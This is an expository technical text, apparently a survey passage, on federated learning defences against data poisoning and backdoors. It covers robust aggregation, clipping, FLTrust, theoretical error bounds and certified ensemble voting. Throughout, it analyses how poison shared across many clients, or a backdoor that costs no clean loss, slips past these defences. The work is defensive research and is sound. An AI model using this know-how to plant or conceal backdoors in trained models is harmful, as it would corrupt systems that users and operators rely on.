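When eight clients are affected, every $(2,\kappa)$-robust rule must output exactly 0.1, whatever its κ, so a better-designed rule of this kind can't help. With $f = 2$, we can let $S$ be the eight affected clients. They all send 0.1, so their spread is zero. This makes the right-hand side of the inequality zero, which leaves 0.1 as the only possible output. With three affected clients and $f = 3$, the same argument applied to the seven clean clients forces the output to be 0.

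The example also shows where the lower limit on κ comes from. If $S$ contains the two clean clients and six of the affected ones, their average is 0.075 and their variance is 0.001875. The output of 0.1 is 0.025 from that average, so the squared distance is 0.000625, a third of the variance. κ must therefore be at least 1/3, which is $f/(n-2f)$ for $n = 10$ and $f = 2$.

Allouah and colleagues improve the weaker rules by adding a preliminary step, nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself. This reduces κ to roughly the lowest possible order. When eight clients are affected, though, mixing changes the two clean values from 0 to 0.075 before the main rule runs, because each clean client's eight nearest updates include six poisoned ones.

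Real updates are much noisier than this, and the noise can help the attacker. The median is exactly 0 with three affected clients only because the seven clean ones agree exactly. If clean clients normally varied by about 0.5 either way in this coordinate, a shift of 0.1 in three clients would be small compared with that variation, and the median would move by roughly 0.03 on average, as the mean does. An honest majority would then not be enough to keep the backdoor out of this coordinate.

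### Clipping large updates and adding noise

Norm clipping relies on the size of an update. An attacker who controls one client in a round knows that averaging will dilute its update, so it may multiply the update by a large factor to compensate. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, make this ineffective by shrinking every update longer than a threshold $M$:

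$$\Delta_k \;\to\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert \Delta_k\rVert / M\right)}$$

The server leaves updates shorter than $M$ unchanged and scales longer ones down to length $M$. It can then add a little random noise to mask what remains of a backdoor. Differential privacy, a method of hiding any one person's influence on a model, uses the same two steps but with far more noise than Sun and colleagues add.

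In their handwriting experiments, thirty clients took part in each round, one of them malicious, and about 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 largely stopped the attack. If all clients have equal weight, one malicious client can then move the average by at most 3/30 = 0.1. Thirty affected clients could move it just as far if each update included a push of only 0.1 in the backdoor's direction. These updates would not need to be unusually long, so the server would not clip them.

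Clipping doesn't strictly require an honest majority, but it does require the clients' combined push towards the backdoor to be small. The added noise can mask small pushes, but it varies randomly from round to round, while affected clients push in the same direction every time they train. Noise strong enough to hide that consistent push would probably also hide rare but legitimate patterns that only a few clients' data contain.

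### Comparing the directions of updates

Many filters compare the directions of updates instead of their lengths, because two updates of the same length can point in different directions. They mostly use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

FoolsGold, introduced by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), is unusual in treating similar updates as a warning sign. It targets sybils, fake clients that one attacker runs in large numbers. Sybils share a goal, so they send similar updates, while honest clients with different data should send more varied ones. The server compares the updates from every pair of clients and gives less weight to clients whose updates closely resemble another's. As *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) explains,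 a "pardoning" step then restores honest clients caught by the comparison, and the server rescales the scores so that the highest is 1, which assumes that at least one client is honest.

FoolsGold therefore works without an honest majority, and Fung and colleagues set no limit on the number of attackers. It does need honest clients to differ from one another. It could help when clients share a poisoned source. If several clients had bought their whole dataset from the same poisoned vendor, they would look like sybils and FoolsGold would reduce their weight. It would also reduce the weight of clients that shared clean data. If each client mixed a few poisoned samples into a large set of its own records, those records would make the updates differ, and FoolsGold would have little similarity to detect.

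FLAME again treats outlying updates as suspicious. The server groups the updates by cosine similarity and keeps the largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients. It then clips the updates in that group to the median length and adds noise, to limit the influence of any malicious update that got into the group. Clipping and noise also limit the influence of affected clients, but if the poison is widespread, those clients make up most of the group that the server keeps.

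In FreqFed, the server uses a discrete cosine transform to convert each update into frequency components. It then groups the clients by their low-frequency components and averages the updates from the largest group. This may make backdoors easier to detect, but the server still assumes that the largest group is clean.

In FoundationFL, the server adds artificial updates to those it receives from clients, then applies an existing rule, the median or the trimmed mean, to the full set. The artificial updates can strengthen the honest group when the attackers nearly match it in number. But the server has to model them on the updates it received, so if most of those carry the backdoor, the artificial ones probably will too.

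### The honest majority in recent defences

Newer defences have become much better at separating unusual honest clients from malicious ones. Most still need the majority to be clean.

In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that more than half of the clients selected in each round are honest. FAROS first exaggerates the differences between updates by raising the size of each normalised entry to a power. The power is higher when the updates are close together, because Hu and colleagues treat a small spread as a possible sign of a stealthy attack. The server then finds the clients whose updates are most similar and judges the rest against the centre of this core group. If most clients have trained on the same poisoned samples, their updates may well be the most similar. The core would then be poisoned, and exaggerating the differences would make the clean clients stand out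 more from it.

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The server measures how much the clients' updates disagree in direction at each layer. It groups the clients by the five layers with the most disagreement, provisionally trusts the largest group, and then corrects the grouping with a second comparison. In the paper's tests against malicious minorities, this worked well, with few false alarms. If the server still considers a client malicious, it keeps the client in the aggregation but replaces the suspicious layers of its update with those of the most similar trusted client, and gives the result a reduced weight.

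That is a good way to keep the useful part of a bad update. If most clients are poisoned, however, the server could flag a clean client and swap its layers that conflict with the backdoor for layers from a poisoned client. The clean client's update would then help spread the backdoor. Abacha and colleagues did not test this case, which lies outside their assumptions.

AlignIns, a direction-alignment inspection method, checks the overall direction of each client's update and whether its most important entries have the same sign (positive or negative) as those of the other clients. The server takes the majority sign for each entry as the expected one, so with enough affected clients the expected signs would include the backdoor's. Abacha and colleagues also note that AlignIns has trouble when honest clients differ a lot.

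In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), Fenaux, Wang and colleagues explain the limits of such methods more generally. They describe a backdoor by its deviation, the distance between the expected update of a malicious client and that of a benign one. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work when the deviation is large. But any such method that still lets the model learn will accept some updates, so a backdoor with a small enough deviation gets through. To counter backdoors with small deviations, they propose retraining the combined model on clean data. They too assume that only a minority of clients are malicious. An affected client with a low poison ratio would probably have a small deviation, and if every client is affected, there is no benign client to measure the deviation from.

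Even theory that deals with bad data usually limits the number of corrupted clients. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, distinguish clients that send arbitrary messages from clients that train faithfully on poisoned data, and find that poisoned data does less harm. In both cases they assume that at most $f$ clients are corrupted, with $f < n/2$. They also use a stricter form of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness, in which the permitted error depends only on how much the updates in $S$ vary in the direction where they vary most, not on their total variation. The stricter form makes no difference if those updates agree on the backdoor.

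The assumption of an honest majority may persist because of how researchers classify attackers. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) sorts them by role into participants, the server and external parties. The external attackers intercept messages, try to extract private information, copy the model or use the finished service. The list doesn't include someone who sells or publishes training data, so researchers who start from it have little reason to question the assumption.

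### A trusted dataset on the server

The usual reply is that the server doesn't need a majority if it has some clean data of its own. In FLTrust, the best-known method of this kind, the server trains on a small trusted dataset in every round and gets a reference update $\Delta_0$. It gives each client a trust score

$$t_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big)$$

then rescales the client updates to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them with the trust scores as weights. A client whose update points away from the reference gets no weight at all, and this remains true even if most clients are malicious.

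In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) have the server measure the loss of each client's model on the trusted data. The server then splits the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and averages only the models from the low-loss group. Only the server and one client have to be honest.

The reply is right about the number of honest clients, but the server now depends on its own data being clean and on the comparison revealing the backdoor.

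Testing client models by their loss is poorly suited to detecting backdoors, even when the test data is clean. Kritharakis and colleagues tested attacks that used wrong labels, reversed updates and random noise, all of which damage ordinary performance. A backdoor mostly leaves ordinary performance intact, so a backdoored model can pass the test and be placed in the low-loss group.

FLTrust's comparison is more sensitive, but may not be sensitive enough. Suppose the average gradients on clean and poisoned samples are equally long and at right angles, and each client takes one step on all its data. The table gives the trust scores of three kinds of client when the server's data is clean and when a tenth of it comes from the poisoned source.

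| Client's data | Trust score with clean server data | Trust score with 10% poisoned server data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.994 |
| 10% poisoned | 0.994 | 1 |
| Entirely poisoned | 0 | 0.11 |

When the server has clean data, FLTrust excludes a client whose data is all poisoned. A client with 10% poisoned data scores 0.994 and keeps almost all its weight, so if every client is like this, the average is as poisoned as it would be without the defence. These scores assume that the poisoned gradient is at right angles to the clean one, which is a simplification. A poisoned gradient that pointed against the clean one would lower the score, but the client's update will still look mostly ordinary because nine tenths of its data is.

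If the server's data comes from the same source as the clients', the scores all shift slightly in the backdoor's favour. The partly poisoned clients now match the reference perfectly, while the clean ones score slightly lower. The entirely poisoned client, which FLTrust would otherwise exclude, gets some weight.

The damage could be much greater with the loss-based method. For example, suppose a server dataset has 100 samples, ten of them poisoned. A clean model has an average loss of 0.5 on the 90 ordinary samples and 5 on the poisoned ones, because it predicts the correct labels rather than the attacker's, so its overall loss is 0.95. A backdoored model that has learned both kinds of sample has an average loss of 0.5 on both. The server would therefore put the clean clients in the high-loss group and exclude them.

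How likely this is depends on where the server gets its data. Fenaux and colleagues, who need a clean dataset for their retraining step, suggest using a trusted client's data, samples that users have agreed to share, or public data. In their main experiments the server has 2,000 samples, which is somewhat fewer than the average client has and few enough for an organisation to collect and check itself. Public data is cheaper but riskiest here, because the clients may well have downloaded the same set. A trusted client's data is safe only if it came from a different source, since even honest clients can unknowingly hold poisoned data.

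## Proofs about faults that lie in the data

The definition of (f, κ)-robustness applies to vectors that arrive at a server, regardless of the data that produced them. Farhadkhani and colleagues instead study honest clients whose data is bad. They prove that, by their measure of error, a method that withstands Byzantine clients is also close to the best possible against poisoned data, so defences against Byzantine clients are not overkill in this setting. They also cover the case in which every client holds some bad samples, which most theory leaves out. But they measure error by the loss on clean data, and a model can have the lowest possible clean loss and still contain a backdoor.

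### What the bounds measure

Suppose that up to $f$ of $n$ clients hold fully poisoned data. Let $Q_H(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on the clean data of the other clients, and $Q^*$ its lowest possible value. The error of a trained model $\hat\theta$ is its excess loss, $Q_H(\hat\theta) - Q^*$. Three quantities determine how small this can be:

- $\zeta^2$ limits how much the clean clients differ from one another. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the mean gradient of all the clean clients.
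- $\sigma^2$ limits how much samples differ within a client. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between the gradient of one clean sample and the mean gradient of its client.
- $\mu$ links the gradient to the excess loss through the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, $\lVert \nabla Q_H(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge 2\mu\,(Q_H(\theta) - Q^*)$. Wherever the loss is well above its minimum, the gradient has to be large, so gradient descent can't get stuck there.

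The proofs also assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the weights. Some non-convex losses satisfy the PL condition, but a language model's loss is not guaranteed to.

### Why some error is unavoidable

With $f$ fully poisoned clients, no algorithm that trains on gradients can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

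"Order" here means up to a constant factor. The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the server but have different right answers. Suppose ten clients want to fit a single number to their data by least squares, and one client may be poisoned. Nine clients hold only the value 0 and the tenth holds only the value 9. If the tenth client is poisoned, the right answer is 0. If the tenth is honest but unusual and one of the others is poisoned, the right answer is the mean of eight 0s and a 9, which is 1. The server receives the same data in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The best compromise is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in both cases, and more rounds of training don't help. The two right answers can be further apart when honest clients can differ more from each other, which is why $\zeta^2$ appears in the formula.

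Farhadkhani and colleagues then give an algorithm that achieves this order of error even if the $f$ clients are Byzantine. Each client sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, and the server takes the trimmed mean of these momentums. So, up to a constant factor, a client that can send arbitrary values in every round does no more harm to clean loss than a client with bad data. The algorithm requires $f$ to stay below half of the clients by a fixed proportion.

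The constant factor between the bounds can be large. With ten clients, one of them faulty, the proofs give a lower bound of about $0.03\,\zeta^2/\mu$ and an upper bound, after long training, of about $3.8\,\zeta^2/\mu$. The theorems therefore establish how the error grows with the number of faulty clients much more precisely than its size.

### When every client has some bad samples

For scattered poison, Farhadkhani and colleagues use their model of partly poisoned local data, with up to $b$ corrupt samples among each client's $m$. Up to $f$ clients may still be fully poisoned. The best excess loss that any algorithm can guarantee is then of the order of

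$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right)$$

The lower bound for the $\sigma^2$ term comes from a case much like a shared download. All the clients have identical datasets, so comparing them gives no more information than looking at one. In that dataset, $b$ samples differ from the rest. They may be corrupt, or they may be rare but genuine, with the corruption somewhere among the others. As in the example with ten clients, the two possibilities look the same but have different right answers.

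The algorithm that achieves the combined bound trims twice in each round:

1. The server sends the current weights to the clients.
2. Each client computes a separate gradient for every one of its $m$ samples.
3. In each coordinate, the client drops the $b$ highest and the $b$ lowest values, averages the rest and sends the result.
4. The server does the same with the vectors it receives, dropping $f$ values at each end, and updates the model.

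The client's trimming in step 3 protects against scattered poison. The server could not do this trimming because it receives only one vector from each client, and ordinary averaging on the client would already have mixed in the poisoned gradients. Trimming on the client also works under secure aggregation because it happens before the client masks its update.

In return, each client must compute a separate gradient for every sample in its dataset in every round, whereas ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a small batch. The client also has to choose $b$, which must be less than half of $m$, without knowing how many of its samples are bad.

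*PROFL* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also puts the robust step on the client. It studies models whose use changes the data that clients later collect, such as navigation apps that redirect traffic. It allows a share of every client's samples to come from an arbitrary distribution, and proves under a PL condition that training ends up near the best model, at a distance that depends on how much contamination remains. The method aims to remove only samples whose gradients stand apart from the rest and pull strongly in one direction, so a few inconspicuous backdoor samples could presumably remain.

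### The bound for one hundred poisoned samples

For the earlier example, in which 100 of the ten clients' 1,000 samples are poisoned, the formula gives the following errors, leaving out constants.

| Placement of the poison | $f$ | $b$ | Order of the excess clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one client | 1 | 0 | $0.1\,\zeta^2/\mu$ |
| Twenty in each of five clients | 0 | 20 | $0.2\,\sigma^2/\mu$ |
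| Ten in every client | 0 | 10 | $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$ |

The middle row has a higher figure than the last row, although the number of poisoned samples is the same, because $b$ is a limit for the worst-affected client. The five clean clients therefore do not lower the figure. The five affected clients cannot be counted as fully poisoned instead, since $f$ must be less than half of $n$.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that, for the same share of bad data, concentrated poison is worse than scattered poison when clients' data differ a lot, as they often do in practice. When honest clients differ, a server can't easily tell a poisoned client from an unusual one. A client that compares its own samples with one another doesn't have this problem, because differences between clients don't affect the comparison, so the term for scattered poison doesn't include $\zeta^2$.

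The argument is sound, but the conclusion holds only if $\zeta^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$. The two add up to roughly the total variation among all clean samples' gradients, so more than half of that variation would have to lie between clients rather than within them. If each client drew its 100 samples at random from one common pool, $\zeta^2$ would be about $\sigma^2/100$. By the formula, scattered poison would then be about a hundred times worse. Federations whose clients take most of their data from the same sources are probably closer to this case.

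The ranking also assumes that clients do the trimming. If they average their gradients as usual, the guarantee for scattered poison doesn't apply.

### A backdoor that costs no clean loss

Farhadkhani and colleagues considered only untargeted attacks, which are meant to make the model worse overall, and left attacks on specific kinds of input to future work. It is easy to construct a backdoor that their bound would miss, though they don't give an example.

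Take a linear model with two inputs. The ordinary input $x$ is either 1 or −1, and the right answer equals $x$. The trigger input $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 in all clean data. The model's score is

$$s = w\,x + v\,t$$

and it predicts 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. On clean data the squared error is always $(w-1)^2$. The trigger's weight $v$ doesn't appear in it, so every model with $w = 1$ has the lowest possible clean loss, whatever the value of $v$.

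Now suppose that someone adds the trigger to inputs with $x = -1$, labels them 1, and gets ten of these samples into each client's set of 100. The average loss over all the data becomes

$$0.9\,(w-1)^2 + 0.1\,(v-w-1)^2$$

which is zero at $w = 1$ and $v = 2$. Plain averaging with one small gradient step per round converges to these weights. The model then answers every clean input correctly, with an excess clean loss of exactly 0. But when the trigger accompanies $x = -1$, the score is $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the attack success rate is 100%. A bound on clean loss can't distinguish this model from the harmless one with $v = 0$, however tight the bound is.

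A stronger assumption about the loss would rule this out in principle. A strongly convex loss satisfies

$$Q_H(\theta) - Q^* \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^*\rVert^2$$

for a single best set of weights $\theta^*$. An excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ then keeps all the weights, including any that respond to a trigger, within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\mu}$ of the clean solution. The clean loss in the example is not strongly convex, because changing $v$ doesn't change it at all. It does satisfy the weaker PL condition, with $\mu = 2$. Under that condition, a small excess loss means that the weights are close to *some* set of weights with the lowest loss, and the backdoored weights are one such set.

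Even strong convexity may not help much. Training often includes a small penalty on large weights, which would make the example's loss strongly convex. With a penalty of $0.005\,v^2$, the clean solution has $v = 0$, and the backdoor at $v = 2$ adds 0.02 to the loss. So a proof that the excess loss is at most 0.02 would not rule out the complete backdoor.

However, the algorithm that trims on the client does better in this example than its theorem guarantees. The gradient for $v$ is zero on each client's 90 clean samples and nonzero on at most ten poisoned ones. Dropping the ten highest and the ten lowest values leaves only zeros, so $v$ stays at its starting value of 0. Trimming only at the server would not prevent $v$ from moving, because all ten clients would send the same nonzero gradient for it.

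In a neural network, the trigger mostly uses weights that ordinary inputs also use, so clean gradients are not zero there. Suppose the gradients of 90 clean samples in some coordinate are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and ten poisoned samples all have the value 0.5. The plain average is 0.05. Trimming ten values at each end removes only clean samples, because the poisoned ones aren't extreme, and raises the average to about 0.063. Client-side trimming can therefore slightly strengthen a trigger that blends in with the ordinary data, although it can remove one that stands out. A proof that rules out a backdoor would have to cover the model's output on inputs with the trigger, as certificates for single predictions do.

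### Do Byzantine clients do more harm on new data?

Byzantine clients and poisoned clients are equally harmful, up to constants, when harm is measured by excess loss on clean data. But Boudou and colleagues (ICML 2026) find that they differ in their effect on generalisation, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data.

They measure it through uniform stability, which is the most the model's loss can change on any input when one sample at one honest client is replaced and the model is retrained. If the loss changes very little, the model doesn't depend much on any one training sample and should do about as well on new data as on old. Their main results concern convex losses and a server that averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best, meaning those with the smallest variance in the direction where they vary most.

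Faulty clients make training less stable. The added instability is proportional to $f/(n-f)$ for poisoned clients. For Byzantine clients it is at least of the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once they make up a third of the total. For 15 clients, the number in the paper's simulation, the two expressions give these values, again without constants:

| Faulty clients out of 15 | Poisoned data | Byzantine |
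|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

Boudou and colleagues have no comparable lower bound for Byzantine clients when these make up less than one third of all clients. In the simulation, though, Byzantine clients did more damage at every number of clients from one to seven.

The difference arises because a poisoned client can't react. Its dataset stays the same once training begins, and its updates are still gradients of a smooth loss. A Byzantine client can watch the other clients' messages and behave completely differently when they change slightly, so replacing one sample can change the model a lot.

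Poisoned data still causes some instability, because it can change which updates the server selects. Suppose a server averages the two closest of three updates, and the clients send 0, −1 and 0.99. The server picks 0 and 0.99 and takes a step of about 0.5. If replacing one of the first client's 100 samples changes that client's update from 0 to −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and the step reverses direction, to about −0.5.

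The result is mildly reassuring for honest clients with bad data, but only if they are a minority, because the proofs assume $f < n/2$. Boudou and colleagues leave the case where every client has some bad samples to future work. Stability is also no evidence against a backdoor. If the model learns the backdoor both before and after one clean sample is replaced, its loss on inputs with the trigger hardly changes, so the training counts as stable.

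They suggest that clients could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show that their updates come from a dataset they committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A Byzantine client could then do nothing worse than train on bad data. As they point out, the proofs would not protect against the bad data itself, and a client with poisoned data would still pass the check.

### Learning from batches when some are bad

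Another line of theory leaves gradients aside and asks what anyone could learn from data that arrives in batches, some of them corrupt. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, have in mind millions of phone users, each of whom types too little to show which word usually follows another. The aim is to estimate a probability distribution $p$ over a finite set, such as the possible next words. Each user supplies a batch of at least $k$ samples. A share $\varepsilon$ of the users may supply anything at all. The others draw their samples from distributions that may differ from $p$ by up to $\eta$, where the difference between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. The best achievable error is of the order of

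$$\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Bad users do less harm as batches get larger, because a large honest batch approximates $p$ fairly accurately and a bad batch must look similar to pass as honest. Larger batches don't reduce the deviation $\eta$, and Qiao and Valiant prove that even infinitely many batches would not remove it.

When clients share a poisoned source, the poison counts towards $\eta$. If a tenth of every client's samples come from a poisoned collection that has nothing in common with the clean data, every batch comes from a distribution that differs from $p$ by 0.2. Adding more such clients does not help, because they all deviate in the same direction, and the data would look exactly the same if the shifted distribution were the true one. By contrast, if one client in a thousand is entirely bad and the rest are clean, the error with 100 samples per client is only on the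 order of 0.0001. The proof that this error is achievable requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 1/900. Later work made the algorithms faster but could not remove the $\eta$ term. The error bound in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) still includes the deviation within good batches.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove something similar for classifiers and other predictive models. They assume that all clean sources sample from the same distribution and that fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. For any class of models that can be learned reliably from clean data in a standard sense, some method's error approaches the best possible as the number of samples per source grows, even if the number of sources stays the same. If the number of samples per source is fixed,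 adding sources need not help, because an adversary can always keep the learner away from the best model.

Much less can be guaranteed with a single dataset. Konstantinov and colleagues cite two classic results for an adversary who can corrupt a share $\alpha$ of the samples. No method can guarantee an error rate below $2\alpha$ or below $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, depending on what the adversary may do, however large the dataset is. For $\alpha = 0.1$ these limits are 20% and 11%. They also prove that merging all the sources and then applying a robust method can't work in general. Knowing which samples came from the same source makes the problem solvable.

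If each of ten clients has 10% bad samples, no client is a clean source, so the positive theorem doesn't apply. But suppose the clients had all mixed samples from one vendor into their own records and noted where each sample came from. Grouping the samples by origin would then give ten clean sources and one bad one, which meets the theorem's requirement that only a minority of sources be corrupt. The vendor's data would also have to resemble the clients' own, and comparing samples across clients without pooling them would need a new protocol. Even so, this is a good theoretical reason for clients to record the origin of their data.

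Both classic limits concern ordinary errors, which a backdoor attacker doesn't want to cause. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a result in 2019 that is closer to backdoors. As Konstantinov and colleagues describe it, an adversary can raise the probability of any chosen "bad property" of the trained model by an amount at least proportional to the share of manipulated sources. Giving the wrong answer to a triggered input could be such a property.

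### Trusted references and distinguishable clients

Some of the theory, like FLTrust, relies on a trusted reference dataset instead of a clean majority. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) gives each source a weight that depends on its discrepancy from the reference. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a model's average loss on the source and on the reference. The method favours sources with a low discrepancy but also spreads the weight over many samples to limit random error. Each client can compute its own discrepancy if the server shares the reference data. Otherwise, the server can estimate it by requesting gradients from the client.

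This is better suited to backdoors than testing one trained model on clean data, because the search covers models that nobody has trained. If a tenth of a source's samples are poisoned, a model that is right on all clean samples and also gives the clean answer to triggered inputs makes errors on 10% of the source and none of the reference. The discrepancy is therefore at least 0.1, even if nobody knows the trigger. However, a large neural network can fit almost any small dataset, so clean sources would probably have a high discrepancy too. Also, if all the sources contain the same poison, their discrepancies are equal and the weights remove none of it, unless the method puts most of the weight on the reference data.

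*Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no reference data. It considers a network without a server, in which clients follow the rules but may hold corrupt data. The method gives clients with suspicious gradients a smaller learning rate, which reduces their influence on the others. Under certain conditions, the result is asymptotically as accurate as if only the normal clients had taken part. These conditions require that fewer than half of the clients are abnormal and that each abnormal client's average gradient is clearly different from zero at the true solution. With a low poison ratio that gradient could be very small, and if all clients are affected there is no normal group left.

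### When the plain mean beats robust rules

Robust aggregation can also do worse than no defence when the poisoned clients are a minority. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider clients that train correctly on data with some wrong labels. They measure error by the squared gradient of the clean clients' loss, averaged over training; the gradient is zero where that loss is flat.

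Peng and colleagues' result depends on two distances. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between a clean client's gradient and the average gradient of all clean clients, and $A$ the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that average. A Byzantine client could make $A$ arbitrarily large, but they prove that $A$ is bounded for softmax regression, a simple kind of classifier, when the only fault is wrong labels. When a share $\rho$ of clients is poisoned, the plain mean's remaining error is on the order of $\rho^2 A^2$, while the error of a robust rule depends on $\xi$.

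If clients' data differ so much that $A$ is at most of order $\xi$, the plain mean's error is of the best possible order, whatever the affected share. The table gives the errors as multiples of $\xi^2$, omitting constants. Centred clipping limits how far any update can be from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the mean.

| Rule | Order of error | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
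|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\rho^2$ | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | $\rho^2/(1-2\rho)^2$ | 0.016 | 4 |
| FABA | $\rho^2/(1-3\rho)^2$ | 0.02 | no guarantee |
| Centred clipping | $\rho$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A likely reason is that robust rules throw away good information when honest clients have different data. If only one client has pictures of the digit 7, its update is an outlier, and a rule that discards it also discards most of what the model could learn about 7s.

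The experiments used ten clients, one of them with poisoned labels, and the results depended heavily on how the data was divided. When each client held a single class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule on both handwritten digits and small colour photographs, though the attack still reduced its accuracy somewhat. When Peng and colleagues divided the digits at random and trained a softmax classifier, the plain mean was clearly worse than the robust rules. When the clients' data differed moderately, FABA and LFighter, a defence designed for label poisoning, did best on that task. The theorem therefore does not justify plain averaging in general.

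The bound for the plain mean is unusual because it holds for any affected share of clients below 1, including a majority. If clients' clean data are alike, a low poison ratio also keeps $A$ small, because a client with a tenth of its samples poisoned has a gradient only about a tenth as far from the clean average as a fully poisoned client's. If clients' data differ a lot, an affected client's gradient can be far from that average even without the poisoned samples, so $A$ can be large however low the poison ratio is. The definition covers only label poisoning, which leaves the inputs unchanged, so it excludes backdoors with a trigger, although a similar limit on $A$ could well hold for them. Even then, the bound would concern only the clean loss. In the linear example, the gradient of the clean loss is zero at $w = 1$ and $v = 2$, so the plain mean would have no error by this measure even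 with the backdoor fully in place.

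## Certificates that count bad clients and certificates that count bad samples

A bound on average loss over clean data can't rule out a backdoor, because clean data contains no triggers. A certificate is a proof that the model gives a particular input the same answer as it would have after clean training, if at most a stated number of clients or samples are corrupt. That input can contain a trigger, so a certificate can cover a backdoor directly.

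The proof shows only that poisoning hasn't changed the answer, which may still be wrong. If a sticker covers half of a road sign, even a model trained on clean data may misread it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore assumes that the attacker's trigger doesn't work on a model trained without poisoned data. This assumption is usually reasonable for small triggers.

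The number in a certificate means little without its unit. Suppose one vendor supplies 25 clients and its data contains 250 poisoned samples.

| Unit | Vendor divides the samples among the clients | Every client gets all the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sources | 1 | 1 |
| Affected clients | 25 | 25 |
| Distinct poisoned samples | 250 | 250 |
| Copies of poisoned samples | 250 | 6,250 |

A certificate for seven clients doesn't cover this case, and neither does one for 100 samples, although only one source is bad.

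### Groups of clients that vote

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) introduced ensemble federated learning. The server trains many models instead of one, each with a small group of clients, using any ordinary federated method. It classifies each input by a majority vote among the models. A client can influence only the models it helped train, so a few malicious clients can change only a limited number of votes, whatever they send.

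The simplest version comes from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*. The server divides the clients into separate groups by hashing their user IDs. Clients can't change their IDs after registering, so a malicious client can't move to another group. The server also fixes the random seeds, so that the same clients with the same data always produce the same model. If the winning label gets $n_y$ votes and the runner-up $n_z$, the vote is safe against

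$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious clients, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

With 25 groups and a vote of 20 to 5, $m^*$ is 7. In the worst case, each malicious client is in a different group and switches that group's vote from the winner to the runner-up. Seven malicious clients would leave the winner ahead 13 to 12, and an eighth would reverse the result.

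The proof doesn't depend on why a client's update is bad, so it covers affected clients as well as malicious ones. But a shared source can easily affect more than seven clients, and the guarantee no longer holds once it reaches eight groups. If it reaches one client in every group, it could change all 25 votes. Hashing makes this worse by spreading a vendor's customers across the groups. If a tenth of all clients are affected, about five of the 25 groups will be affected in a federation of 50 clients, about eight with 100 clients, and nearly all with 1,000.

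An attack can fail even when it exceeds the certificate's limit, because the certificate assumes that one bad client is enough to control its group's model. An affected client with a few poisoned samples among 40 clean clients may have no effect on the vote.

The server can apply the formula even if some of its models are already poisoned, because if corrupting seven clients couldn't change the result, restoring seven corrupt clients couldn't change it either. However, the server can't tell from the vote whether more than seven clients are corrupt. If a vendor's poison has backdoored 20 of the 25 models, an input with the trigger gets 20 votes for the attacker's answer and 5 for the right one, so the formula again gives 7, but for the wrong answer.

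### How many clients the vote can cover

The 2021 version draws random groups of clients that may overlap. Cao and colleagues trained 500 models on handwritten digits, each using ten clients out of 1,000. With 20 malicious clients, the certified accuracy was 88%, meaning that the ensemble classified 88% of test images correctly with a certificate covering at least 20 malicious clients. Certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious clients, because nearly half of all possible groups of ten then contain at least one of them and the method can't certify even a unanimous vote.

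Smaller groups tolerate more malicious clients. With 500 separate groups averaging two clients each, Cao and colleagues certified 81% accuracy on the digits against 100 malicious clients out of 1,000, and 74% when clients' data differed more. Random groups of the same size had lower certified accuracy against a few malicious clients but higher certified accuracy against many. Certified accuracy was similar for inputs with a backdoor trigger, since a small trigger hardly affects a clean model.

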